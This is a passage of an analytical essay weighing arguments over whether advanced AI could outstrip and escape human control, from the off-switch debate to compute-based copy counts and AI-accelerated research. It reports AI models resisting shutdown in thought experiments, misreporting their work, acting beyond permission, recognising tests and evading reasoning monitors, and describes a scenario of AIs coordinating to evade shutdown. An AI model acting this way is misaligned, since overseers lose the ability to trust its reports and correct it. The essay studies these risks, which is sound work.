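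Russell called his point a simple mathematical observation, and he was right within his toy model, but one goal in one invented environment can't establish a thesis about most goals. The *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* finds that both sides of the thread were confused because nobody in it was clear about how such claims depend on the environment. Alex Turner and colleagues later proved more generally that, in environments with certain symmetries, most possible reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which usually means not being switched off. But their theorem is about optimal behaviour, and real training produces systems that are far from optimal.

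Russell's result also depends on the robot losing no reward by pressing the button. Suppose pressing it reduces the reward by c. The expected reward for pressing is then 1 − c, so the robot presses only if c is smaller than p. If the chance of being switched off is 1 per cent and c is 0.05, the robot does not press the button.

Zador and LeCun each gave a reason to expect that a robot would have a strong incentive not to kill people. Zador said that killing people is risky for any robot that isn't omnipotent, since the people may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. LeCun said that designers would add a penalty for killing people to the robot's objective. He compared Russell's argument to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes.

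However, a penalty on the button doesn't stop the robot from staying on in other ways. A robot that locks the kitchen door behind it still gets its full reward without a penalty. Zador himself suggested that an omnipotent robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that there are too many such exceptions to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have got it right.

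### Whether people can correct mistakes in time

LeCun also argued that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so people can turn it off then. He said people can add new terms to the objective when something goes wrong, and that even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses. He also argued that a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power, since specialised machines beat general ones.

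LeCun's first argument holds for fetching coffee but not for an open-ended task such as making money. His last assumes that people have managed to align the second machine, which is the original problem. His best argument was that machines should be easier to correct than people, companies or governments, because engineers can change a machine's objectives directly. He noted that people have always had to set objectives for one another and for institutions through education and law. He cited Facebook, which had stopped ranking content to maximise clicks after the bad effects became clear.

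Russell thought this example proved his case. Facebook's platform was powerful because it reached billions of people, and the company had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun found the example unremarkable because people had fixed the bad side effect after it appeared. He said people would make mistakes with AI, as they had with early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars without seat belts.

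That treats AI like Aaronson's printing press, where people cause harm, notice it and correct it. Russell offered fossil-fuel companies as a case where correction has failed so far. People created corporations to pursue profit, not to threaten humanity, yet these companies saw global warming coming decades ago and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to restrain them. Bengio, who was trying to mediate, thought that a wrong objective does more harm and leaves less time to react when whoever pursues it has more power. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell would not.

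LeCun also cited orangutans as evidence against instrumental convergence. He wrote that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, since otherwise it would be hard to explain "the lack of domination behavior" in solitary animals such as orangutans. More power would presumably help an orangutan get fruit and mates, so we might expect orangutans to seek power if instrumental reasoning were a strong force. But an orangutan can't plan to take control of the forest, and would gain little from trying if it could. Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents that can work out what would help them and act on it, so an animal without those abilities is a weak test of the claim.

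LeCun's other objection was that almost no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to meet an objective, and it then carried out its task without reference to that objective. This fairly described the image classifiers of the time, but AI agents now work through long tasks and find their own ways around obstacles.

LeCun has not changed his mind about drives. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reports a later post in which he expects AI to exceed humans in every domain but humans to remain in charge. According to Futurism, he has said that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". In his design for future AI, a component called the Intrinsic Cost module is supposed to keep the system kind and controllable. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical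 alignment problem* argues that this could work, but only if researchers solve a hard, unsolved problem with that module.

### Orangutans did not make humans

The exchange points to a more basic objection to the analogy, which is that people design AI systems, train them and decide which ones to release, while orangutans did none of this with humans. If people can choose what an AI wants, what happened to orangutans may be weak evidence of what will happen to people.

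The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich examine this objection in *The Selfish Machine*, a paper that Boudry (2025) summarises in an essay of the same name. They were responding to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that AI already undergoes natural selection because AI systems vary, later versions inherit traits from earlier ones, and the market keeps the successful versions. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour selfish, deceptive systems, as competition in nature has favoured selfish animals.

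Boudry accepts that AI meets the minimum conditions for natural selection, but he notes that dogs do too, and most dogs are friendly because breeders have not let the aggressive ones reproduce. He counts something as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI meets that test because companies decide which models to build and release, and customers mostly want models that are safe and helpful. He points to aviation, a fiercely competitive industry that became much safer because passengers insisted on it. But he agrees with Hendrycks that it could be dangerous to let superintelligent systems compete and reproduce without human selection.

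Dogs also show the limits of breeding. Breeders select for how a dog behaves in front of them, and after thousands of years dogs still sometimes bite. Boudry attributes this to their wolf ancestry and hopes that AI, which has no wild ancestor, need not have an instinct for self-preservation. But language models do have a kind of inheritance, because they learn by imitating enormous amounts of text written by evolved creatures who wanted to live and often wanted power.

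Training has a similar limit even without that inheritance. Engineers reward some of an AI system's outputs and penalise others, and the process adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the rewarded outputs become more common. They don't write an aim into the system, and many different aims could produce the same outputs. Suppose human testers reward a system whenever they approve of its work. It could learn to do good work, or it could learn to do whatever gets approval. These two aims lead to different behaviour only when the system does something the testers can't check.

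The objection is therefore right that people have far more influence over AI than orangutans had over humans. But that influence is over how AI behaves during training, and the analogy is about how it behaves after people have handed over power. How well behaviour during training predicts behaviour after the handover is an empirical question.

### What trained systems did in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September the company said it would not release the model. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be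 unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping models within their authorised scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) also reports that the new model had become more persistent.

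This looks like a mild version of the coffee robot. A system that tries harder to finish its task has more reason to treat a missing permission as an obstacle, even without a drive for dominance. But nothing in these reports indicates that the model sought power for its own sake or tried to prevent its cancellation. OpenAI's staff found the problem before release and shelved the model, as LeCun would have predicted. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company planned to look for the cause, keep the same base model and use further training to reward the right behaviour.

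This kind of correction has worked before, at least partly. In July 2026 OpenAI reported pausing internal use of a long-running model after the model took unwanted actions while pursuing its tasks. Engineers turned the failures into tests and found that systems that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. The same month, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, so the method evidently had not caught everything.

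The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release. In simulated security exercises, Astra carried out an unauthorised attack in more than a quarter of runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in about one run in sixteen. In some runs, Astra reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. The institute cautioned that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off and that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The results undermine the hope that a system that understands a rule will follow it, though they don't show how often the released product would break one.

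In 2025 Anthropic judged that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. Its main reasons were that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and probably lacked the skill to carry out complex sabotage undetected. The second reason becomes weaker as models improve, so a low rating for one model doesn't necessarily apply to its successors.

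By November OpenAI had cut off internet access for the models involved and resumed training. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new model. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that equal scores now indicate a setback. That may be too strong, but good results are harder to interpret when a model can recognise a test, because it may behave differently when it thinks the task is real.

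### A mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has the same worry as Russell but has proposed something close to LeCun's solution. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he suggested building AI with something like a mother's concern for her baby. He said that a mother and baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. A crying baby can get an adult out of bed, and the adult then uses their greater intelligence to work out what the baby needs.

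The example of mothers and babies is an exception to the pattern of humans and orangutans, and it doesn't require the weaker party to be able to threaten the stronger. But evolution, not the babies, made mothers care, over millions of years in which the infants of indifferent mothers tended to die. Engineers would have to produce the same result by training, with the difficulties described above. Maternal care also sometimes fails in humans.

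Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, disagreed with Hinton's framing at the same conference and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her concern about agency is justified. A baby can summon its mother but doesn't decide where the family lives, so people in the baby's position would have given up most of the autonomy that Russell's gorilla problem is about.

### Whether knowledge improves goals

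LeCun and many of the people he argues against agree that intelligence and goals are separate. The strong form of this idea, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. LeCun finds the idea reassuring because it lets people give AI harmless goals, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky find it alarming because a superintelligence could have a goal that is worthless to us. Their standard example is an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

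Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), rejects the orthogonality thesis as a practical guide. He accepts that a brilliant mind devoted to making paperclips could exist, but thinks it would usually take effort to separate intelligence from decent goals so completely. He calls his alternative the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery. In the usual story, the paperclip AI masters human moral philosophy to deceive people but never uses it to question its goal of making paperclips. Aaronson thinks this is possible but far from obvious.

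He also treats the Second World War as a test. The Allies attracted more of the best scientists and philosophers, partly because their cause was better, and they won. He admits exceptions, such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who stayed to work in Nazi Germany. He also doubts that an AI should be described as having a single fixed goal, since one could say that ChatGPT aims to be helpful, to predict the next word, both, or neither. He gives about a 2 per cent chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction.

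The point about fixed goals has held up fairly well. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults lay in how it balanced persistence, permission and honesty, not in pursuing one goal regardless of the consequences. The argument from education is weaker as a guide to AI, because the people whose sympathies widened had some sympathy to begin with. The history of orangutans gives it mixed support, since educated societies passed laws to protect them but orangutan numbers kept falling. An AI whose goals had improved as much as ours have might still leave us in a bad position.

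### Taking instructions from ants

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, argues that even if people built a superintelligence that sincerely wanted to do what they asked, they might not know what to ask for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2026), he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve the ants' interests as the ants understand them. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by the humans.

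In the first, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, because ants have no concept of it, so they watch the colonies collapse when an epidemic comes. In the second, the ants have given humans a reward for killing anteaters, and the humans breed anteaters on farms to kill more of them. In other memoirs, the humans follow tighter rules. Under one, they may only give information, but they can't explain infection to an ant. Under another, they may take only actions that an ant would recognise, which rules out using a fungicide.

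Looser rules cause different problems. In the sixth memoir, the humans treat the anthill as sacred and fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it, while the ants stay on Earth unchanged. In the last, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, since an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature. He suspects that the council would end up acting on its own view of what is good for ants, and the mother in Hinton's analogy is in much the same position.

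Conitzer concedes one difference in the comparison, which is that humans create AI but ants did not create humans. He thinks this doesn't matter for his purposes, since he is asking what successful alignment would look like, not how to achieve it. The size of the gap in understanding matters more. An orangutan couldn't explain what it wants from a land-use policy, but people who study orangutans have a good idea that it wants the forest left standing and no one shooting at it. People can say much more about what they want, and can revise their wishes when someone explains a new option. Conitzer's problem is therefore most serious if AI comes to have ideas that no human could grasp even with help. He thinks this is possible, and offers our continuing trouble with quantum physics as some evidence that human understanding has limits.

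He also suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest kind of AI in mind. One possibility he considers more realistic than a small overall lead is a system that is worse than people in some respects but far better in others, such as speed or scale. People could still tell such a system what they wanted but might not be able to keep up with what it did.

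## From human-level AI to a gap like ours over apes: Karnofsky's count of copies

Premise 3 was that AI will exceed human cognition by about as much as humans exceed the other great apes. A single human-level system would only be like adding one more capable person with a computer to the existing billions of people. People who expect more say that AI systems could either stay near human level but become very numerous and very fast, or become much better at thinking than anyone alive. For the premise to hold, either route has to give AI an advantage over human society as a whole.

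### Three hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky worked through the first route in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that around 2036 a company trains one system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training the system takes far more computing than running it, so when training ends, the company can use the same computers to run many copies.

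Karnofsky based his figures on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. The unit is the FLOP, one basic arithmetic operation on a chip. He assumed that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second:

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds

10^16 seconds ÷ 3.15 × 10^7 seconds per year ≈ 317 million years

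The computing power used to train the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky calculates that this is over 1,000 times the number of staff at Intel or Google, over 100 times the size of the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies a computer cluster could run at once depends on how long it took to train the AI. A cluster that took a year could run 317 million copies. One that took three months must be four times as fast, so it could run almost 1.3 billion.

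The result also moves a long way with the running cost. Karnofsky's 10^14 is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. If the training cost stays the same and only the running cost changes, the count looks like this:

| FLOP per second for one copy | Copies running for a year | Share of 5 billion working-age people |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3.2 billion | 63% |
| 10^14 (Karnofsky's figure) | 317 million | 6.3% |
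| 10^15 (Cotra's central estimate) | 32 million | 0.6% |
| 10^16 | 3.2 million | 0.06% |

Karnofsky notes that using all of Cotra's central assumptions would raise his total, since they also imply a much larger training run. Even the number of copies in the bottom row would be a bigger workforce than any company has, but it would be far too small to rival humanity. In that case, his argument depends on the number of copies growing. He expects the copies to earn money that pays for more hardware, and to find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have.

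Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a lower count in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. A million copies at those speeds would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Amodei's copies would also be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, so his scenario combines the two routes.

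Laboratories have so far reported much smaller numbers. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, roughly one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. This does not test his estimate, because those agents could not do everything a remote worker can, and the count excludes the copies serving customers.

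Anthropic's figures on supervision are more informative, because they show that people already look at almost none of what these agents do. A monitoring system checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or some 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. With 300 million copies, human control would depend almost entirely on AI systems monitoring other AI systems, and Karnofsky worries that AI systems might coordinate.

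Karnofsky's post assumes, without arguing for it, that the AIs would turn against humanity. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together against humanity, and to consider who would win. People could switch off the servers, but he thinks a large population of AIs would find ways around that, for example by persuading or paying humans to rent servers for them. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack civilisation over the internet. That would be a serious threat, but it is closer to a war between two human societies than to what happened to orangutans. Copies of one system would probably share the same blind spots, so 300 million of them would be worth less than 300 million different people, though they might find it easier to cooperate.

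### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Speed could make the gap between AI and us more like the gap between us and apes. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Aaronson imagines an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster, so that ten years of thought take less than four days. Given what physicists knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson adds similarly fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, with thousands of copies of each. He thinks ordinary people would soon have little intellectual work left beyond understanding the AIs' ideas and carrying them out. He writes that the AIs would run rings around us, "not exactly as we do around chimpanzees, but not exactly unlike it either".

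Pinker made two objections to this. The first was that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a fixed increase in speed hardly helps. If each extra feature of a theory doubles the number of candidates, a thousandfold speed-up lets the AI search theories with only ten more features in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. Aaronson replied, apparently correctly, that he had given his AI Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the possibilities before adding the speed.

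Pinker's other objection was that science has to wait for particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, which take time however fast anyone thinks. If experiments that can't be sped up take a tenth of the time needed for a discovery, even infinitely fast thinking would make the discovery only ten times faster. Kevin Kelly makes the same point in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), where he uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Even the cleverest reader of the existing literature couldn't work out how cells age, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet.

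This is a good reason to doubt that a fast AI would cure cancer in a week. It is less reassuring about whether we could control one, because an AI may not need any new science to gain power. Trading, persuading people and breaking into computers involve far less waiting than a drug trial. Similarly, people drove orangutans out of much of Borneo's forest with tools that already existed.

### The village idiot, Einstein and Magnus Carlsen

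The second route requires a lot of room above the best human minds. People who expect a large gap often picture intelligence as a line with species marked along it. In Vinding's version, rats score 30, chimpanzees 60, the village idiot 90, an average person 98 and Einstein 100, while future AI would be hundreds of points higher. The village idiot and Einstein are ten points apart, so an AI that climbed steadily would get from one to the other in a third of the time it had taken to get from chimpanzee to village idiot, and would then keep going.

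Vinding checks this picture against chess, where the Elo system rates players. A beginner has about 300 points, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3600. Carlsen is therefore about 2,600 points above a beginner but only about 700 below a perfect player. On the line with Einstein at 100, by contrast, most of the distance lies above Einstein.

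Elo ratings predict the share of points each player will take, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. For the weaker player, with a rating D points lower:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

When D is 700, 10^1.75 is about 56, so the expected score is 1/57, or a little under 1.8 per cent. The exact gap between 2882 and 3600 is 718 points, which gives 1.6 per cent, close to Vinding's "around 1.5". Over a hundred games, Carlsen could expect about three draws and 97 defeats.

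Vinding is right that humans cover a wide range in chess, and that a perfect player would not be very far above the top of it. But the best humans would still lose almost every game to such a player, and for the orangutan analogy, who wins matters more than the size of the gap.

His estimate of the ceiling is also uncertain. Rating lists for chess programs already put Stockfish, one of the strongest, at around 3600 or slightly higher. Either the best programs are close to perfect or the ceiling is higher than Vinding thought. We can't tell which from the lists, because they rate programs on games against other programs, so a program's 3600 is not strictly comparable with Carlsen's 2882. Very strong players also draw most of their games with each other, which keeps their ratings close together even if one understands the game much better.

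Chess is also a limited comparison because its rules fix the pieces, so a better player can only make better use of the same sixteen. Humans came to control orangutans largely by inventing new technology, such as guns, roads and chainsaws, and nobody knows how great an advantage that kind of invention can give.

Computers also improved slowly at chess. They first beat human novices in the 1950s and the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, when they had about a million times as much computing power. If every skill were like that, people would have decades between the first competent AI and the first one that nobody could match.

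Recent progress in other fields has been much faster. Amodei wrote in early 2026 that AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years before and was starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. He runs a company that sells AI, but AI has also improved quickly on tests of research skills. CORE-Bench gives a system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Benchmark scores stop at 100 per cent, though, so a saturated benchmark may cover only a small part of the human range. Elo has no upper limit, so it is a better measure of how wide that range is, but the recent results are better evidence that AI may not take forty years to cross it.

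### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Pinker and Kelly think it is a mistake to rank minds on a single scale. Kelly asks his readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus and a blue whale, and says zoology has no way to do this. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly also thinks designers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. Machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut any human, but no single machine beats an average human at every physical task. He expects the same to hold for mental tasks.

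Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By this definition, a clever basketball strategy for winning is stupid if the team is trying to lose. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that engineers will build "just better and better gadgets" and never a superintelligence.

The writer Sarah Constantin pointed out that Pinker accepts *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from IQ tests because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Pinker answered her in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022) by comparing *g* to an overall score in the pentathlon. He argued that good swimmers may on average be better fencers too, but the total doesn't explain how bodies work, and no one can extrapolate it to design a superathlete.

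Aaronson replied that he could recognise a superintelligence without a theory of one. It would exceed von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. Aaronson saw no reason to think human brains were near the physical limit, because the width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a shortage of energy had all kept them small, and evolution had never selected them for number theory. This also answers Kelly's suggestion that humans might already be at the maximum. Aaronson added that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have used Pinker's argument to doubt that one device would ever play music, keep a diary, order food and do hard sums, as computers now do.

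The part of Pinker's case about gadgets has dated. In 2022 he noted that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one. People now use a single language model for both, and for programming and mathematics as well. Kelly's point about trade-offs may still be correct, but premise 3 can do without one machine that is best at everything. A general system could pass each job to a specialised one, and people could lose control to the whole collection. (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who see AI as normal technology, prefer to ask about power and leave intelligence aside.)

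Their objection does apply to how people measure AI progress. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). The index combines results from many tests, much like Pinker's pentathlon. People can use it to rank models and see whether they are improving faster than before, but a score of 65 doesn't place a model on a scale that also includes chimpanzees and Einstein.

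### AI's part in AI research

The two routes can combine in AI research. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Shulman explains that a company can use some of its computing power to train a larger AI, rather than using all of it to run more copies of the one it has. If the copies can do AI research, many human-level systems could produce systems above human level, which could then do better research. AI researchers call this process recursive self-improvement when it no longer needs people.

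Anthropic now publishes a measure of how far this has gone, the R&D Automation Index. Its scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where an AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without a human. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. It did at least large parts of the task in more than 90 per cent of the work, and reached AL5 in none. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports Anthropic's own caveats that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may be unreliable judges of work done by AI.

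The index measures who does the work, not how fast research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly, people did the rest at their old speed, and shares of work were also shares of time, the whole would go only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Larger gains have to come from the tasks that people and AI share. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that the company responded by having Claude also check every proposed change to its code. Anthropic tested this reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on its website and found that it would have caught about a third of them.

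METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff to find out how much the company's research had sped up. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

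CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though METR called that figure uncertain. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Anthropic employees who used its best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right about their own tasks, the company could speed up far less, because some steps still depend on people or experiments. They may also have been wrong. In May 2026 METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on an earlier staff survey, because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

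The 1.9 figure has weaknesses too, and Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) lists several that METR reported. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's overall range for the acceleration was 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details could help other companies go faster, and accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check.

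Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. It fitted several curves to past results on each measure and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. The finding undercuts Kelly's 2017 claim that spending on AI was growing exponentially but its results were not. However, Epoch AI traces the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer. One good idea from human researchers could produce such an acceleration without any feedback loop.

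Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that Anthropic's previous estimate of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 once METR included the newest internal models. Someone who looked only at released products could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. He adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

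Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, so it did not yet consider the doubling established. METR had already doubted an earlier judgement of this kind. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

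Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Doubling the pace would not be enough for that, because each improvement would also have to make the next one come sooner. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year, but it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. As long as that is true, research can't go much faster than people can decide what to try next.

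## Electricity and other general-purpose technologies: the view that AI is normal technology

Faster AI research produces better models, but people still have to put those models to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that this takes decades and gives people many chances to stay in control. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and object that both optimists and pessimists treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

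They therefore disagree with both parts of Aaronson's sentence. They think earlier technologies are a good guide to AI unless specific evidence shows otherwise, and they don't expect AI to be to people what people are to orangutans.

### Three uses of "normal"

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how people should treat it. In all three uses, they mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that doing so requires no drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

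Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to stay in control of AI because they expect companies, regulators and courts to insist on it. Their prediction therefore depends partly on people following their recommendations. If those institutions stopped insisting on human control, AI could no longer be a normal technology in ten years, even if it is one today.

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they mean only that people should treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They expect its social effects to be large and hard to predict, as those of cars and social media were. In September 2025 they published a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, correcting the many readers who had taken "normal" to mean unimportant.

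### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, habits and laws change to suit it. In slides for a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave different measures for each stage, with benchmarks for methods, trials with real users for products, surveys for early adoption and economic statistics for the changes that follow. A record benchmark score is therefore evidence only about invention. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which is what language models are best at, and very little of lawyers' daily work.

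"AI as Normal Technology" argues that progress at every stage has a speed limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took over two decades because developers couldn't let cars that drove badly loose on real roads.

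A failure in hospitals shows why people are slow to trust AI with serious decisions. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, and the tool used those prescriptions as an input, so it was partly predicting cases that doctors already suspected.

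### How electricity reached the factory floor

Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in New York in 1882. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the economic historian Paul David, who showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) how long American factories took to benefit from electricity. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the factories' mechanical power. They supplied about half by 1920, and the big gains in productivity came in the decade after that.

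A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, whether or not that suited the work. The whole system turned even when only a few machines were in use, and a fault in the shaft could stop every machine. The first owners to try electricity usually replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but fuel was a small part of their costs.

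The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then lay out the machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory, and an owner whose steam plant still worked had little reason to scrap it. Managers also had to learn to organise the new layout, which gave workers more autonomy and called for different hiring and training. These changes took about forty years from the opening of Edison's station.

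Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same course. They think companies that want AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for employees are repeating the mistake of the factory owners who replaced the engine but kept the belts.

Unlike electricity, AI can help speed up its own adoption, which weakens the comparison. An AI system can already help a company rewrite its procedures and connect its old software. AI could shorten a delay like electricity's forty years if most of that time went on working out what to do, but it would help much less if the time went on waiting for old equipment to wear out and getting people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of the second kind of delay is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

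### Intelligence and power

Like Pinker and Kelly, Narayanan and Kapoor reject ranking species on a single scale of intelligence. They think the important quantity is power, defined as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Henrich, they attribute the growth of human power to knowledge and tools rather than better brains.

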